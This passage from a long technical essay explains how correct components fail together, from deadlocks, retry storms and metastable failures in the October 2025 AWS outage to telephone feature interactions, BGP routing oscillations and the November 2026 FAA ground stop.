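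If all five philosophers get hungry at once and each picks up the left fork, every right fork is in a neighbour's hand and they all wait forever. Dijkstra called this a "deadly embrace". The program has the safety property he wanted, that no two neighbours eat at the same time, but it lacks the liveness property that a hungry philosopher eventually eats.

One solution is to make picking up both forks a single atomic step. Another is to number the forks and have each philosopher pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. If some philosophers were stuck under this rule, each of those holding a fork would be waiting for a higher-numbered one, whose holder would also be stuck, waiting for a fork with a still higher number. The numbers would have to rise forever, which is impossible with five forks. Dijkstra used an argument of this kind for any finite arrangement of philosophers, but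 he found the solution ugly because the numbering is so arbitrary. He would accept it only where waits were extremely rare and always very short.

Many distributed systems, including DynamoDB's DNS automation, use locks that expire instead. A crashed or stuck process then can't block the others indefinitely, but a slow one may continue after its lock expires, and the system needs something like Kleppmann's numbers to stop it.

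## How can components that each restore stability keep a system unstable?

Expiring locks also affected the recovery from the October 2025 outage. AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual machines, and a program called the DropletWorkflow Manager holds an expiring lock, called a lease, on each physical server that runs them. According to AWS, the manager renews each lease by checking the server's state every few minutes, a check that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB's address was missing, leases across the region slowly expired. Virtual machines already running kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

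When engineers restored the address at 2:25 am, the manager began renewing the leases. There were so many servers that its attempts timed out, and it queued further attempts, which added to the backlog. AWS called this "congestive collapse". The DNS race that began the outage was over, yet the manager made no progress for nearly two hours. AWS had no established procedure for the situation, and its engineers tried several remedies. At 4:14 am they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the manager's machines. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

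A metastable failure sustains itself after the disturbance that triggered it has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), and found such failures much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. They are hard to predict partly because each component may be behaving sensibly. For example, a program that gets no answer should usually try again.

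### The arithmetic of a retry storm

Retries sustained more than half of the metastable failures studied in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022). Engineers call this kind of failure a retry storm. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates one with two components, a server and a retrier that stands in for all the clients. The server can handle 35 requests a step. The retrier passes on 30 new requests a step, keeps a list of those still unanswered, and sends another copy of each after every four steps without an answer. The server puts originals and copies in a single queue and serves them in order of arrival.

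A rough calculation, which treats all flows as smooth, shows how a surge can leave this system stuck. The server needs four steps to clear 140 requests, so a request that joins a longer queue will time out before its turn. Suppose the surge leaves the queue above 140 and clients then go back to sending 30 requests a step. At least the last four steps' requests, 4 × 30 = 120, are now unanswered. The retrier copies each of them every four steps, which adds 120/4 = 30 copies a step. So 60 requests arrive each step, the server handles 35, and the queue grows by 25 even though demand is back to normal. As waits get longer, more requests are unanswered at once, so the retrier adds more copies and the queue grows faster.

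| Wait for an answer | Unanswered requests | Copies per step | Total arrivals per step | Change in queue per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 steps | Under 120 | 0 | 30 | −5 |
| Just over 4 steps | About 120 | 30 | 60 | +25 |
| Just over 8 steps | About 240 | 60 | 90 | +55 |

The server also gets less useful work done. Once half the queue is copies, the server spends about half of its 35 units on requests it has already answered. It then answers only 17 or 18 new requests each step, while 30 more come in.

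By the same arithmetic, such a system is hard to rescue. With waits just over four steps, every request reaches the server twice, so the queue shrinks only if clients send fewer than 17.5 new requests a step. With waits just over eight steps, every request arrives three times and the limit falls below 12. The server therefore can't recover after the surge under a load of 30 new requests a step, which it could have carried indefinitely before.

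The real tipping point depends on the timers and the shape of the surge. A queue slightly above 140 shrinks by five requests a step until the first copies arrive, so it may still recover. In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a smaller surge disrupted the system only temporarily. After a larger one, the list of unanswered requests grew without limit and useful output collapsed.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, smaller model. Its server handles 3 requests a round. If more than 4 are waiting, the system copies the excess, up to 3 copies a round, and the copies join the queue a round later. If clients send a burst of 8 requests and then nothing more, the queue length goes 8, 5, 5, 3, 1, 0. After a burst of 10, it goes 10, 7, 7, 7 and stays at 7 forever, even though clients are sending nothing, because the server removes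 3 requests each round and 3 copies replace them. The 2026 model, by contrast, would recover if clients stopped sending for long enough, because its retrier stops copying a request once it has an answer.

*Animations for System Builders* (Brooker, 2026) uses recordings of real programs to answer engineers who doubt that well-tested software behaves like this. One recording shows Postgres, a widely used database, running on a single machine. It easily handled 20 queries a second while the data it needed was in memory. A spike in load then filled much of the memory with running queries, at 12 megabytes each, so the database had to fetch data from disk and every query became slower. Retries also prolong large outages. Microsoft's Exchange email service failed for almost 18 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, and Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) reports that retries by clients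 delayed its recovery.

### Corrections that disturb each other

Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace these failures to the way components are connected. They give each component a potential, a number that measures how far it is from where it should be, with zero meaning it is there. For the server, the potential is the number of queued requests beyond what it can serve in one step, max(0, *Q* − 35). For the retrier, it is the number of unanswered requests above a threshold of (35 − 30) × 4 = 20. At that threshold, 20 overdue requests would generate five copies a step, which is exactly the server's spare capacity.

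A component is stabilising if its own actions never raise its potential, and if the potential falls to zero and stays there as long as the surroundings behave well. The server meets this definition if fewer than 35 requests, including copies, reach it each step. The retrier meets it if it receives more answers than new requests. Each component is therefore stabilising on its own, but when they run together, each depends on the other for these conditions. After a large surge, the retrier sends too many copies and the server returns too few useful answers, so neither has the conditions it needs to stabilise.

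Metadata's *Metastability as a failed conditional discharge of rely-guarantee composition* (2026) models the same pair of components in TLA+ and reaches a similar conclusion. Its server handles three units of work a round and clients send at most two, so ordinary demand never exceeds capacity. The system gets stuck only after a shock pushes it outside the conditions that the components' guarantees depend on.

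A property is compositional if a system is sure to have it whenever every component does. Stabilising is not compositional, even when the components can help each other stabilise. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such components compatible, meaning that each one stabilises once the components that affect it have stabilised and the outside world behaves well. Compatibility doesn't determine which component stabilises first.

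They define a metastable fault as a cycle of components in which each has some action that can raise the next one's potential, or fail to lower it when it is above zero. A metastable failure is a run in which the environment is well-behaved but the system never settles permanently. They prove that a system of compatible, stabilising components can have a metastable failure only if it has a metastable fault. If there is no such cycle, at least one component has neighbours that never disturb it, so it settles. It then counts as part of the well-behaved environment of the others, and the argument repeats until every component has settled.

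This result lets engineers look for the fault by examining components in pairs, perhaps with a model checker, instead of exploring the joint behaviour of the whole system. It depends on choosing suitable potentials, and on simultaneous actions having the same effect as some one-at-a-time order. It is better at ruling out instability than at predicting it, because any system with retries is likely to contain such a cycle, and many of these systems run for years without trouble. *Modeling Metastability* makes a similar point about feedback. It proves that metastability requires a loop in which some quantity depends on its own earlier value, but an ordinary queue also has such a loop and always recovers.

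Scheduling, the order in which the system carries out its work, turns the fault into a failure. The retrier in the example sends copies every four steps no matter how congested the server is, and the server treats copies like originals. Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose changing either behavior. With exponential backoff, the retrier waits longer after each failed attempt, until the pauses are long enough for the server to catch up. The researchers prefer to give the server two queues and have it serve originals first, because clients then avoid the longer waits of backoff.

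Two queues would work by changing only the order in which the server handles requests, with originals before copies. Suppose the surge leaves 140 originals waiting. Each step, 30 more arrive and the server handles 35, so the backlog of originals is gone after 28 steps, however many copies have piled up in the other queue. From then on, the server answers new requests before they time out, so the retrier makes no more copies, and the server uses its spare five units a step to clear the old ones.

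Limiting the number of retries is not enough to prevent the failure, according to the same paper. In September 2026, Uber described another approach, error ownership, which aims to separate retries that help from those that make things worse.

### Workers that take turns going to sleep

A metastable failure can take forms other than a growing queue. Farahbakhsh and colleagues analyse an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, using the company's internal report. A cluster manager on the platform is designed to keep a minimum number of machines, or workers, active. Active workers send it regular signals called heartbeats. If a worker's heartbeats stop, the manager sends it a command to sleep and wakes an idle worker to replace it.

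After several workers crashed, the rest had to share their load. The overloaded workers were still running but too busy to send heartbeats on time, so the manager put them to sleep and ordered replacements to wake. A worker falls asleep almost at once, but waking one can require setting up a new virtual machine, so for a while even fewer workers were active. When the replacements arrived, they were overloaded too and missed heartbeats. The number of active workers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

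Replacing a silent worker is a good response to a crash, and an overloaded worker naturally drops less urgent tasks such as heartbeats. The problem was that each silent worker was put to sleep before its replacement had woken up. The proposed remedy is to make disturbing actions tentative and postpone them until the stabilising ones have taken effect. The redesigned manager marks a silent worker as "snoozing" but leaves it running for longer than the wake-up time plus the heartbeat timeout. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, for example, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds. If it waited only slightly more than 60, each worker would go to sleep after its own replacement woke up, but possibly still before some other worker did.

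The proof that this works uses an invariant. Whenever the manager moves a worker from "active" to "snoozing", it also starts waking an idle one. If none is idle, it keeps the silent worker on a separate list and tries again later. The number of workers that are active, waking or on that list therefore never changes, so enough replacements are always on their way. All pending wake-ups finish before the next sleep order takes effect. Once enough workers are active, heartbeats resume and the manager stops putting workers to sleep.

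Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove this for one kind of disturbance, in which workers crash during a limited period and all eventually recover. The proof holds for whatever mix of active and idle workers, records and timers the crashes leave behind. It assumes that the minimum number of workers can carry the load, that overload ends as soon as that many are active, that the manager itself is not overloaded, and that its messages get through. A lasting rise in traffic would break the first assumption, and the delay would not work as intended if workers took longer to wake up than engineers estimated.

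Their claim that designers could have seen the danger in advance is weaker. They simulated 40 workers in 1,000 runs, which took about three minutes, and plotted which way the system tended to move from each state. The plot clearly showed tendencies both towards recovery and away from it. However, the simulated workers already skipped heartbeats under overload and took time to wake, the two details that had caused the real incident. The outsiders who modelled the DynamoDB race also had the benefit of hindsight. The redesigned manager is more persuasive because its designers did not need to know why heartbeats go missing.

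### Health checks that removed healthy machines

Something similar happened later in the October 2025 outage, after the lease manager recovered. A different program had to send network settings to all the newly started virtual machines, and it fell behind. AWS's Network Load Balancer brought some of these machines into service before their settings arrived, so its health checks failed even though, as AWS explains, the machines themselves were healthy. The system removed machines from DNS after a failed check and put them back when the next one succeeded.

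This switching back and forth increased the load on the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that withdrew capacity from entire availability zones, leaving some applications with too little to carry their load. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic failover, which let all the healthy machines return to service and ended the connection errors.

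The leases are the clearer example of a metastable failure because DynamoDB was working again throughout the collapse. The health-check switching also reinforced itself while it lasted, but network settings, the original cause, kept arriving late until 10:36 am, an hour after engineers stepped in. It is therefore unclear whether the switching would have continued without that cause.

AWS's planned changes address the feedback as well as the DNS fault. AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover, and would slow incoming work in EC2's network-settings system based on queue length. It also planned to test the lease manager's recovery procedure. Testing normal operation would not have revealed the collapse, because the manager had to renew so many leases at once only after losing them.

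### Overload as a cause and as a symptom

Earlier researchers described metastable failures mainly through overload. Huang and colleagues, building on the work of Bronson's group, call a system stable when its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload. They call it vulnerable when it can handle its load only as long as nothing goes wrong. A trigger can push a vulnerable system into the metastable state, where a sustaining effect keeps it overloaded.

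Operators choose to run vulnerable systems because they cost less. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90 percent of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache then loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database. Huang and colleagues sort failures into four types, by whether the trigger adds load or removes capacity and whether the effect that sustains the failure adds load or removes capacity.

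Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that this describes the symptom rather than the cause. In a retry storm, the repeated requests add load and also reduce useful capacity, because the server spends time on them. Classifying the storm as only one of these hides how each effect produces the other. They also argue that a focus on overload leads engineers to cut client traffic when changing the order of work would be a better remedy, and that it doesn't cover failures such as the oscillating workers.

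In the cache example, when the cache is empty, requests wait so long at the database that the web server gives up on them and never stores the late answers. The cache therefore stays empty and the database stays overloaded. The proposed repair is for the web server to choose a few requests at random and never give up on those, so that some answers always reach the cache. This removes the cycle between cache and web server without adding capacity or turning clients away, but it would be hard to find by looking only at the amount of load.

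Their other criticisms seem less decisive. Cutting traffic is an emergency measure, and the calculation above shows that a deep enough cut works. Engineers can seldom redesign a queue during an outage. The gaming incident showed up as oscillation, but overload was an essential part of it, and the earlier framework could arguably class it as a self-sustaining loss of capacity. A small circuit in *Modeling Metastability* is a better example for their case. One large input goes round a loop forever and adds a pulse to the output every second round, without any queue overflowing. The paper also mentions such oscillations in real data centres but gives no details.

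Both accounts had precedents. Brooker (2021) praised the paper that introduced the term but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

### Predicting how long recovery takes

An operator whose system is stuck needs to know whether to wait for recovery or intervene. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) try to answer this with probabilities in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*. Their main example is a server that handles 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. In a simulation, the arrival rate rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned to normal. The queue was still full 600 seconds later.

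The paper describes the system with two numbers rather than tracking every request and timer. The first, *u*, is the number of requests at the server, and the second, *v*, is the number in "orbit", meaning those waiting for another attempt. The pair (*u*, *v*) changes at random in small steps, at rates that depend only on its current value, which makes it a continuous-time Markov chain. New arrivals raise *u* and completed requests lower it. The longer the queue, the more likely a new arrival is to time out, in which case it raises *v* as well. Requests in orbit either rejoin the queue or, after their last attempt, drop out.

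Without retries, *v* disappears and the model becomes a textbook queue, which is stable if requests arrive more slowly than the server handles them and unstable otherwise. Metastability appears only when retries are added. Under the same load, short queues then tend to get shorter, while long ones tend to stay long. A simple calculation puts the boundary at 10 × 9 = 90 waiting requests, but the paper places it at about 65 in one passage and about 100 in another, so it is better treated as a range than as an exact number.

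From this model, Alvaro and colleagues can map these tendencies within milliseconds and calculate the expected recovery time within minutes. They can also compare remedies. According to the model, cutting arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second should lead to a quick recovery, and the simulation confirmed this. In their experience at a large cloud company, a model of three servers or fewer is often enough to reproduce a problem, and it takes hours, whereas earlier methods took weeks.

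In the 2026 paper, Farahbakhsh and colleagues define a metastable failure as a run that never settles, a liveness violation that no finite recording could confirm. In the Markov chain model, a full queue always drains eventually, and a state instead counts as metastable if leaving it takes far longer than entering it. The Markov chain definition is more useful to an operator, because a recovery that takes a week is hardly better than none.

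The predictions can be no more accurate than the averages they are based on. The model's results initially differed noticeably from the simulator's, so the researchers had to fit the model to simulated runs, which changed the timeout from 9 seconds to 10.54. They treat the simulator as the truth, so the predictions will also miss any feature of the real service that the simulator leaves out. The method also covers only clients and servers that pass requests in one direction, without loops among the servers, so it could not represent the cluster manager and its workers.

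Farahbakhsh and colleagues' deeper objection to Markov chains in this field is that these models don't record how the system reached its present state. Two queues of the same length can behave very differently if one holds mostly originals and the other mostly copies. A model that keeps only two totals cannot directly show the effect of serving originals first, which is the remedy they recommend.

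Adding detail or servers quickly increases the computation needed. Alvaro and colleagues also studied two servers in a row, each with room for 100 requests in its queue and 20 in orbit. Each server has about 2,000 states and the pair has 4 million, so a table of the rates between the pair's states would have 16 trillion entries. The map of tendencies for the second server looked stable at first glance, but further calculation showed that the system could take about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour.

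## What happens when components follow incompatible rules?

Even without unlucky timing or overload, correct components can also fail together because their rules conflict. Telephone engineers ran into this problem when they added optional features to basic calling. Suppose A's phone blocks calls to a list of numbers, including C's, and B's phone forwards every incoming call to C. When A calls B, the blocking feature checks the number A dialled, doesn't find it on the list, and lets the call through. The forwarding feature then sends the call to C, so A is connected to a number on the blocked list.

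Engineers call this a feature interaction. Each feature worked as described, and whether anything went wrong depends on the specification. There is no fault if the blocking feature must "refuse the call when A dials a listed number". If it must "never connect A to a listed number", the call violates the specification, and checking the dialled number is not enough to prevent this, because B's forwarding acts later. Zave stresses in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* that some interactions are helpful and that the line between good and bad ones is often subjective.

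### Too many combinations to test

With *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a phone system with 100 features has 4,950. At one minute per test, testing every pair would take about three and a half days, every group of three 16 weeks, and every group of four about seven and a half years.

Testing features in pairs is not enough, because some conflicts appear only in larger groups. If B forwards calls to C, C forwards to D, and D forwards to B, a call to any of them is forwarded forever unless the phone system limits how many times a call can be forwarded. With only two of those three settings, every call reaches a phone that rings. It also matters whose phone has which feature. If the caller's phone and the receiver's phone each have one of 100 features, there are 10,000 possible arrangements, and each may behave differently when a line is busy or a second call comes in.

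In *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, Kolberg and Magill expected that the number of services would grow dramatically after deregulation and that services from several providers would have to work together. Filtering is a quick, rough check that picks out the combinations worth analysing in detail. For that analysis, engineers can describe each feature formally and have a program search for states in which two features compete for the same equipment or one changes information that the other relies on.

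After designers find a conflict, they still have to decide what should happen. Zave gives the example of features that handle a call to a busy phone. One forwards the call, another interrupts the person on the phone, and a third tries again later. If someone subscribes to more than one, the phone system needs a way to select which to apply.

The simplest solution is to give one feature priority. Avaya's *Interactions for Call Forwarding* (2016), part of the manual for an office phone system, sets out such rules feature by feature. If a switchboard attendant uses an override, the system rings the called phone even though forwarding is on. A user cannot request an automatic callback from an extension that is forwarding its calls. But if the request came before forwarding began, the system sends the callback to the forwarding destination.

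Each of these rules covers only a conflict that somebody has noticed. In the blocking example, a priority rule also can't satisfy both A and B, who want different things and may be customers of different companies. Cameron and Velthuijsen reviewed methods for avoiding, detecting and resolving interactions in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems* (1993) and found only partial solutions.

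### Networks that rank their own routes

A phone company can at least impose priorities within its own system, but nobody has that authority over the whole internet. *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies* (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the internet consisted of 75,160 separately run networks by 2023. These networks belong to internet providers, companies, universities and other organisations, and exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP).

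A BGP route is a list of the networks that traffic passes through to reach a destination. Each network receives routes from its neighbours, discards any that include it, and picks the best remaining one. It then adds itself to the list and announces the new route to some or all of its neighbours. Whenever its choice changes, it announces the change.

If every network used the shortest route, this process would always settle. But BGP lets operators give each route a number, called its local preference, which takes priority over length. They may rank a longer route higher because it costs less or performs better, and they often keep their rankings secret. When engineers say a network "prefers" a route, they mean its operators have configured it to rank that route higher.

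Griffin and Wilfong's *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* gives an example called BAD GADGET, in which the networks never settle on routes. Networks 1, 2 and 3 are linked directly to one another and to the destination, network 0. Each prefers a two-step route through one neighbour to its own direct route. Network 1 prefers to go through 3, network 2 through 1, and network 3 through 2. Each two-step route is available only while the neighbour it goes through is using its own direct route.

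In a stable arrangement, each network would therefore have to go through its preferred neighbour if that neighbour goes direct, and go direct otherwise. Suppose network 1 goes direct. Then 2 goes through 1, so 3 goes direct, so 1 should go through 3. Now suppose network 1 goes through 3. Then 2 goes direct, so 3 goes through 2, so 1 should go direct. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no stable arrangement exists. Griffin and Wilfong reach the same result by checking all 16 possible trees of routes, which symmetry reduces to six cases.

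The table follows one possible run, in which one network changes its route at a time.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through 3 | Direct | Direct | 3 switches to its preferred route, through 2 |
| Through 3 | Direct | Through 2 | 1 loses its route through 3 and goes direct |
| Direct | Direct | Through 2 | 2 switches to its preferred route, through 1 |
| Direct | Through 1 | Through 2 | 3 loses its route through 2 and goes direct |
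| Direct | Through 1 | Direct | 1 switches to its preferred route, through 3 |
| Through 3 | Through 1 | Direct | 2 loses its route through 1 and goes direct |

After the sixth change the networks are back where they started. Every order of events fails here because there is no stable state to reach, whereas most orders were harmless in the DynamoDB race. A ring of four networks instead of three would have two stable arrangements, each with every second network using its direct route.

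Griffin and Wilfong concede that BAD GADGET may look contrived, so they offer a more plausible example, called SURPRISE. Three networks normally reach a popular web portal through a fast fourth network. Each has a backup policy of going through one of the other two if its own link to the fast network fails. One of these policies is out of date, because busy administrators haven't changed it since a better link became available. The system is stable until the fast network loses its connection to the portal, which leaves only a connection through a slow network that all three had avoided. Each of them now prefers a neighbour's route through the slow network to its own, which recreates BAD GADGET. The operators had planned only for failures of their own links to the fast network.

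### Why checking the policies is hard

In *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) present a simplified model of BGP in which each network has a ranked list of permitted routes to a single destination. A solution assigns routes so that no network could get a better one from the routes its neighbours are using. They prove that deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete. A computer can therefore check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case.

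Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of routing policies. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Each variable becomes two networks that each prefer to go through the other. The pair has two stable arrangements, because either network can go direct while the other goes through it. One stands for "true" and the other for "false". Each condition becomes a copy of BAD GADGET that settles only if at least one part of the condition holds, because that part supplies a route from outside. The routing system therefore has a stable solution exactly when the puzzle has an answer. With 50 variables, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations of true and false, or about a million billion.

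Even if a stable solution exists, the networks may not reach it. In *Policy Disputes in Path-Vector Protocols*, Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong describe NAUGHTY GADGET, a system of four networks and a destination with 81 possible states. It has exactly one solution but can cycle through other states indefinitely. Fabrikant and Papadimitriou proved in *The complexity of game dynamics* (2008) that deciding whether a set of BGP preferences can oscillate is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than deciding whether a stable solution exists. A stable solution is short enough to write down and check, but an oscillation may pass through an enormous number of states before it repeats.

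These results concern the worst case, and a program might work well on the policies operators use in practice. But operators don't publish those policies in full, which is a more immediate obstacle. Gao and Rexford (2001) add in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* that even the result of a complete check might no longer hold after a link fails or an operator changes a policy.

Operators could instead look for oscillations as they happen. Routers can temporarily ignore routes that change too often, but Griffin and Wilfong point out that this only makes the oscillation run in "slow motion". Ignoring these routes also doesn't reveal the cause, because a policy conflict and a faulty router look the same from outside.

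### Ruling out circular preferences

Griffin and colleagues also found that the absence of a dispute wheel guarantees stability. A dispute wheel is a ring of networks in which each ranks its path to the next network, followed by that next network's route to the destination, at least as high as its own route. In BAD GADGET, the networks' own routes are their direct links to the destination, and the paths around the ring are the links between neighbours. A system without a dispute wheel has exactly one solution, always reaches it, and still settles if links fail.

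This explains why choosing the shortest or cheapest route is safe. If every network ranks routes by total cost, a dispute wheel requires

cost(*R*ᵢ) + cost(*Q*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ cost(*Q*ᵢ)

for every network in the ring. When we add up these inequalities, the *Q* terms cancel, because each appears once on both sides. The total cost of the *R*s must then be zero or less, which is impossible if every link has a positive cost.

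Networks can avoid dispute wheels without ranking routes by cost, but checking for a wheel directly would still require knowing everyone's policies. Gao and Rexford found rules that networks can follow without revealing them. In their account, most links are of two kinds. A customer may pay a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet, or two peers may carry traffic between their respective customers free of charge. Their guarantee depends on three conditions:

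- A network announces routes learned from its customers to all its neighbours, but announces routes learned from peers and providers only to its customers.
- A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
- No network is its own provider, directly or through a chain of other providers.

Operators have a financial reason to follow the announcement and preference rules. A network earns money from traffic it sends to customers, and it gains nothing by carrying traffic between two of its providers.

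The proof starts at the destination and works up from customers to providers. The destination's providers learn routes from it, their own providers learn routes from them, and so on. Any network that has a customer route uses one, and its customers announce to it only routes they learned from their own customers, so its choice depends only on networks below it. Since the chain of providers never loops back, these choices settle one after another.

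The remaining networks have no customer route, so they use one from a peer or provider. Peers announce only their customer routes, which have already settled. Providers either have settled customer routes or depend on peers and on networks still higher up, so the remaining choices settle from the top down. The argument holds for any order of messages, as long as every network keeps processing them, and it still holds if any links or networks are lost. As with Dijkstra's numbered forks, the dependencies are arranged so that they can't form a circle.

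Applying the conditions to BAD GADGET shows what they rule out. Suppose network 0 is a customer of the other three. Network 1 may then prefer the route through 3 only if 3 is its customer. By the same reasoning, 1 must be a customer of 2, and 2 a customer of 3. Each of these three networks would then be its own indirect provider, which the conditions forbid.

No network can tell from its own contracts whether such a loop exists. Gao and Rexford consider one unlikely because networks usually buy service from larger networks. A registry could check for loops knowing only who pays whom, which is far easier than analysing every network's preferences. The time needed for the check grows roughly in proportion to the number of networks and links.

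Gao and Rexford assume that any two networks have a single relationship, but some pairs have different relationships in different places. They also offer a looser rule, which lets a network rank peer routes equally with customer routes, provided that no loop appears even when we treat all networks joined by peering as one. A network that peers with its provider's provider breaks this requirement. In *question about peering relationships* (2025), a thread on the NANOG network operators' mailing list, one operator replied that this does happen and is "very often a mess".

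### How far networks keep to the rules

In autumn 2011, Gill, Schapira and Goldberg surveyed 97 network operators for *A Survey of Interdomain Routing Policies*. Among those that carry traffic for other networks, 87 percent said they always preferred customer routes, and 68 percent said they followed both the preference rule and the announcement rule. Reasons for exceptions included mutual backup agreements, and one respondent wrote "Secret sauce, secret agreements." The respondents were volunteers, and large networks were over-represented.

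The survey also found that about three quarters of those who answered the question had routers that break some ties by choosing the route they learned first. The standard models leave this out, since they assume that a network's choice depends only on its policy and the routes available. Gill and colleagues say that the effect of this tie-breaking on stability is poorly understood.

Kastanakis and colleagues examined actual router settings to see whether networks ranked customers above peers and peers above providers. A 2003 study had found that, on average, more than 99 percent of routes fitted this order. Twenty years later, the average across ten networks was 83 percent, with a range of 39 to 99 percent. For peer routes alone, the average was 59 percent. The sample was small because few networks let outsiders see their preferences. Of 76 networks with public servers for viewing routes,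 52 had servers that were offline and 14 had servers that did not show preferences.

Kastanakis and colleagues tested a stricter order than Gao and Rexford's proof requires, so their result doesn't mean that 17 percent of routes are unsafe. Swisscom scored only 44 percent because it ranks peers and providers equally, which the original preference rule allows. Comcast ranks customers and peers equally, which is safe under the looser rule if the requirement about peering loops also holds. M247, a global provider, looks more like a real exception, since only 42 percent of its customer routes fitted the order.

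Operators' published policies look more orderly than the configurations on their routers. Kastanakis and colleagues also read the policies that 32 networks had documented in public registries, and 26 of the networks fitted the expected order completely. Most of these were not the networks whose routers they had examined, so the comparison is rough, but the researchers think the gap probably arises because documented policies differ from working configurations. Amazon's engineers found a similar gap between the design of their DNS system and its code.

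Breaking the rules doesn't always cause an oscillation, because the rules are sufficient for stability but not necessary. However, a single violation can be enough. In one of Gao and Rexford's examples, a version of BAD GADGET with no loop of providers, only network 3 breaks the preference rule, by choosing a provider over a customer. Networks 1 and 2 never settle, even though they follow the rules.

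It is unclear how often this happens. In 2002, Griffin and colleagues did not know whether conflicting policies had caused any of the instability researchers had observed. Gao and Rexford suggested that ordinary commercial practice might explain why the internet had not had such oscillations. That seems plausible, but the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the oscillations are rare, because a policy conflict is hard to tell from a faulty router.

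Links between peers have also become more common, growing from 13 percent of known links in 1998 to 69 percent in 2023, according to Kastanakis and colleagues. Operators therefore have many more routes for which they may want exceptions. In *Policy-rich interdomain routing with local coordination*, Shao and Gao give the example of a University of Massachusetts network with a direct link to the Amherst campus. If that link is congested, the network may prefer to reach the campus through a peer, the Five Colleges network. This is safe if only one of the two networks prefers the other's route, but if both do, they may keep switching routes.

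Shao and Gao propose letting a network prefer some peers to its customers, as long as these preferences, together with the links from providers to customers, do not form a loop. They show that neighbouring networks can check this among themselves without a central registry. Operators would have more freedom than under Gao and Rexford's rules, but they would have to coordinate with neighbours about choices that many now keep secret.

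## How often is interaction, rather than a faulty part, to blame?

The network operators often can't tell a conflict between correct devices from a fault in one of them. Two panels of the US Congress faced the same problem in December 2026, when they asked why the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had halted departures nationwide on 13 November. The companies and officials involved gave different answers.

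### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The FAA directs high-altitude flights from 22 regional centres, whose radar and radio signals travel over a telecommunications network run by a contractor, L3Harris. At about 3:30 pm Eastern time that Friday, the signals became unstable at 17 of the centres, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Traffic resumed at 8:15 pm, after the longest nationwide halt since the attacks of September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the halt did not directly cause all of them.

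The flood of messages that caused the instability came from a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris was replacing old Cisco equipment with a Juniper device. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, described the sequence to a House panel on 1 December (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). Technicians first tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, it still had trouble configuring itself because of a flaw in the fibre optic line, but a technician "forced it through". The flood then started on a backup copper line and spread.

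The traffic amounted to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. A modern server could easily handle that rate of 200 to 250 a second, but it destabilised much older equipment elsewhere in the network. The network recovered once L3Harris blocked both El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas.

L3Harris had already installed 68 similar devices, and the government said that none had caused problems. Even if every installation carried the same independent chance of starting a flood, 68 installations without one would rule out (with 95 percent confidence) only a chance above about 4 percent. The chance probably varied between sites, since most of the 68 may have had sound fibre lines. MPR News also mentions a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier that had acted up.

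### Who was at fault

L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. The company said years of testing had not revealed the incompatibility, and that it had asked the router's manufacturer to modify the software. HPE replied that it does not make the router in question, and that its device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail". Cisco declined to comment.

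HPE's chief executive had already offered an explanation to Burke (2026), in *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*. He said the device had multicasting switched on, which sends one message to many recipients at once, and that this job did not need it. An unnamed source told Burke and Narcisi (2026), in *FAA Stops Installation of HPE Juniper Routers In Wake Of Ground Stop*, that the feature should have been off because the device was communicating with 20-year-old Cisco routers. The FAA disabled multicasting on more than 60 other Juniper devices as a precaution.

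The government's explanation kept changing. The day after the failure, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a faulty router (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). Two days later, he blamed the old Cisco equipment that the flood had overwhelmed (Burke, 2026, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*). Bedford told the House panel that a bad installation and a bad configuration were to blame. He said they had exposed a "design flaw" that nobody had noticed until three elements combined at exactly the same time.

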